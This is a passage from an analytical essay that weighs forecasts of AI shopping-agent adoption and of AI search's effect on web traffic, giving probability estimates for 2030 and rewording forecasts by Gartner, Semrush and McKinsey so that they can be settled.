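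Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less well to integration, the work of connecting a new technology to existing systems. McKinsey argued that agents could spread faster than online or mobile shopping did because they can "ride on the rails" of both. Forter's data support this. The share of agents' orders placed through shops' ordinary pages rose from 15% in early September to 80% by late November. The shops didn't have to build anything for those sales, although Forter warns that some accidentally block agents with software meant to stop bots.

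Trust and liability are harder to overcome, because improving the software doesn't settle who pays for a mistake. Landymore cites a TechCrunch report that more banks are telling customers who use agents that they are on their own if somebody hacks them. An agent that orders correctly 99% of the time would still make a mistake about once a year for someone who buys two things a week. Many people would accept that error rate for dishwasher tablets but not for plane tickets.

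Some people also like shopping. A marketing director quoted by Landymore said that shopping is "not really a problem to be solved". Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, responded to the disappointment over the $20 million by saying that agents were "a three-month-old technology" and that their users seemed to be coming back.

### What a smooth curve misses

AI products change faster than earlier interfaces did, which weakens every comparison in the table. Meta introduced Muse in September 2026. In the week Forter first detected it, agents' orders were up 229% on a month earlier, and by late November Muse was placing 53% of agents' orders. A curve fitted in August could not have included it. Websites changed little between 2003 and 2005, but an agent released next spring may handle purchases that today's agents cannot.

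Extrapolation can also produce forecasts that are too high. Between late 2011 and late 2019, the log odds of the online share of American retail sales rose by 0.11 a year. Extending that line would have given a forecast of nearly 20% for early 2026, but the share was 16.9%. The pandemic pushed the share from 11.9% to 16.3% in one quarter of 2020, well above the line, but then people went back to shops. By the end of 2022 the share had slipped just below the line, and it did not return to 16.3% until 2025. Growth has picked up recently, and PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) put the share at nearly 18% in the third quarter of 2026.

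Growth from a very small share is especially misleading. Online retail's log odds rose by 0.52 in its first year on record, to late 2000, which is faster than the consultant's forecast requires, but rose by only 0.18 the next year. Early buyers are the people who most want a new product, so they don't represent everyone who has yet to try it.

So far, the evidence on shopping favors the slow view. People readily ask AI what to buy, but they still pay for nearly everything themselves. However, this evidence covers only three months of agents, and forecasters have usually underestimated what AI could do, so the forecast range needs a high upper end.

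### A range for 2030

If Fractl asks a similar sample the same question in April 2030, a reasonable central forecast is that 12% of people will say their purchases end in an AI tool, with an 80% chance that the figure falls between 4% and 30%. There is about a 15% chance that it reaches the consultant's 25%.

Most of the forecast range comes from the rates of past changes. If the log odds rose as slowly as online retail's have since 2011, the share in 2030 would be 7%. At online retail's earlier rate, it would be 10%, and at the rate of phones and tablets, 28%. In the central forecast, the log odds rise by 0.24 a year. This is faster than online retail because nobody has to build warehouses or wait for broadband, and slower than phones because people have to hand over their money. The bottom of the range is below today's 5% because that figure may be too high.

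A range like this should change as evidence comes in. For the consultant's forecast to be on course, the share has to be about 7.7% in April 2027, 11.7% in 2028 and 17.4% in 2029. A survey of 1,000 people can distinguish 7.7% from 5%, but not 6% from 5%, so a small rise in 2027 would be weak evidence. Stripe's figures may be more useful. Agents' orders of $400 million over the same days in 2027 would be about 1% of Stripe's 2025 total, and a twentyfold rise on that scale would be a good reason to raise the forecast. A promise from the big banks to refund agents' mistakes would be another. If the share of people who trust AI with a transaction is still near 23% in 2028, the chance of reaching 25% should fall to a few percent.

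The chance that agents will place a quarter of Americans' retail spending by 2030 is much lower, about 1%. Reaching that share would require its log odds to rise for four years at more than three times the rate seen for phones and tablets.

### Forecasts that are not due yet

Several well-known forecasts about AI fall due between 2027 and 2030, and most of them can't be settled as written.

Gartner (2025) predicted in January of that year that "mobile app usage will decrease by 25% due to AI assistants" by 2027. Usage could mean minutes, visits or the number of apps people open, and Gartner gave no baseline. If "by 2027" means by January 1 of that year, the forecast comes due in less than four weeks. AI assistants are also apps, so somebody who gives up a recipe app and spends the same time in ChatGPT's app has done what Gartner described without using apps any less. No published count points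 to a 25% fall. Spending on apps rose in 2025, and Adobe found that Americans spent 12.4% more through mobile devices on Cyber Monday than a year earlier, though its figure includes purchases made in phone browsers.

Gartner's forecast for website traffic is older and more plausible. In December 2023, Gartner (2023) wrote that "brands' organic search traffic will decrease by 50% or more" by 2028, and supported this with a survey in which 79% of 299 consumers expected to use AI search within a year. The survey measured interest in AI search, not how many clicks it would remove. By August 2024, the description of a Gartner webinar, *AI in Marketing* (2024), had softened the claim to "many brands", which could be true if a few hundred companies lost half their visits and everyone else gained. DesignRush, a directory of marketing agencies, changed the claim from website traffic to search engine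 volume, reporting that Gartner expected a 50% fall in 2028.

A fall of 50% over the five years to the end of 2028 is 13% a year. News publishers are losing search visits much faster than that, but a bank's customers often search for the bank by name and can't log in to their account on Google's results page. Gartner has also moderated its view of the cause. It had forecast a 25% drop in search volume by 2026, but in January of that year Gartner (2026) reported that AI tools were "far from replacing traditional channels".

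Semrush made the most often repeated forecast about AI visitors. Handley (2025), in *We Studied the Impact of AI Search on SEO Traffic*, wrote that topics related to digital marketing "may start driving more visitors from AI search" than from traditional search by early 2028. The study covered more than 500 such topics. Its claim that other industries will probably follow is a guess, and people who work in digital marketing are likely to be among the heaviest users of AI. The projection also includes visits that nobody can trace to AI, such as when someone reads an answer and later types in the website's address. The page recommends Semrush's own AI search tools several times.

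Outside that field, Google search sends publishers 500 times as many visits as ChatGPT, by the Reuters Institute's figures. If visits from ChatGPT grew by 91% a year, the rate for AI visits to American shops, and visits from Google fell by 40% a year, the two would become equal in about 2031, after more than five years. The forecast could come true much sooner if Google made AI Mode its standard search page, because Handley counts AI Mode as AI search. Semrush's own president, Levin (2025), predicted in *From search to discovery* that within five years people would be unlikely to tell search engines and AI assistants apart. If so, nobody will be able to say which sends more visitors.

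McKinsey made the largest forecast, that by 2030 agents could "orchestrate" between $900 billion and $1 trillion of American retail revenue, counting only goods. Customer Experience Dive shortened this to agentic commerce reaching "$1 trillion in revenue". But "orchestrate" might include an agent that only compares prices. If agents have to place the orders, the forecast is extreme. Online retail sales were running at about $1.36 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026. If they kept growing at 12% a year, they would reach about $2.2 trillion by mid-2030, and agents would have to place nearly half of that.

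McKinsey's *New front door to the internet* forecast that $750 billion of American revenue would pass through AI-powered search by 2028. That total is easier to reach because the article counts Google's AI Overviews, which it estimated already appeared on about half of Google searches. A purchase might count even if the shopper had only glanced at an Overview beforehand.

The table rewords each forecast so that it can be judged true or false. The probabilities are rough judgements about the reworded versions, and the forecasters might object that they meant something easier to fulfil.

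| Forecaster | Version that can be settled | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2025 | American adults spend at least 25% fewer minutes a day in phone apps in 2027 than in 2024, leaving out AI assistants' own apps, by Sensor Tower's estimates | 3% |
| Gartner, 2023 | In a fixed sample of 500 companies that aren't publishers, the median company gets at most half as many clicks from unpaid Google results in 2028 as in 2023, by Google's Search Console | 35% |
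| Handley, Semrush | In March 2028, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and the Gemini app together send more visits than Google and Bing to 500 digital marketing websites, by Similarweb's estimates | 2% |
| McKinsey, 2028 | In a random sample of American adults who keep a diary of their purchases, people read an AI answer about the product before buying it for purchases worth at least $750 billion a year nationally | 60% |
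| McKinsey, 2030 | AI agents submit the orders for at least $900 billion of goods from American retailers during 2030, by a new question in the Census Bureau's retail survey | 1% |

Two of these checks require action now. The companies in the sample must keep their Search Console records from 2023, and the Census Bureau would have to begin asking about agents before 2030. If the probabilities are right, about one of the five forecasts will come true.
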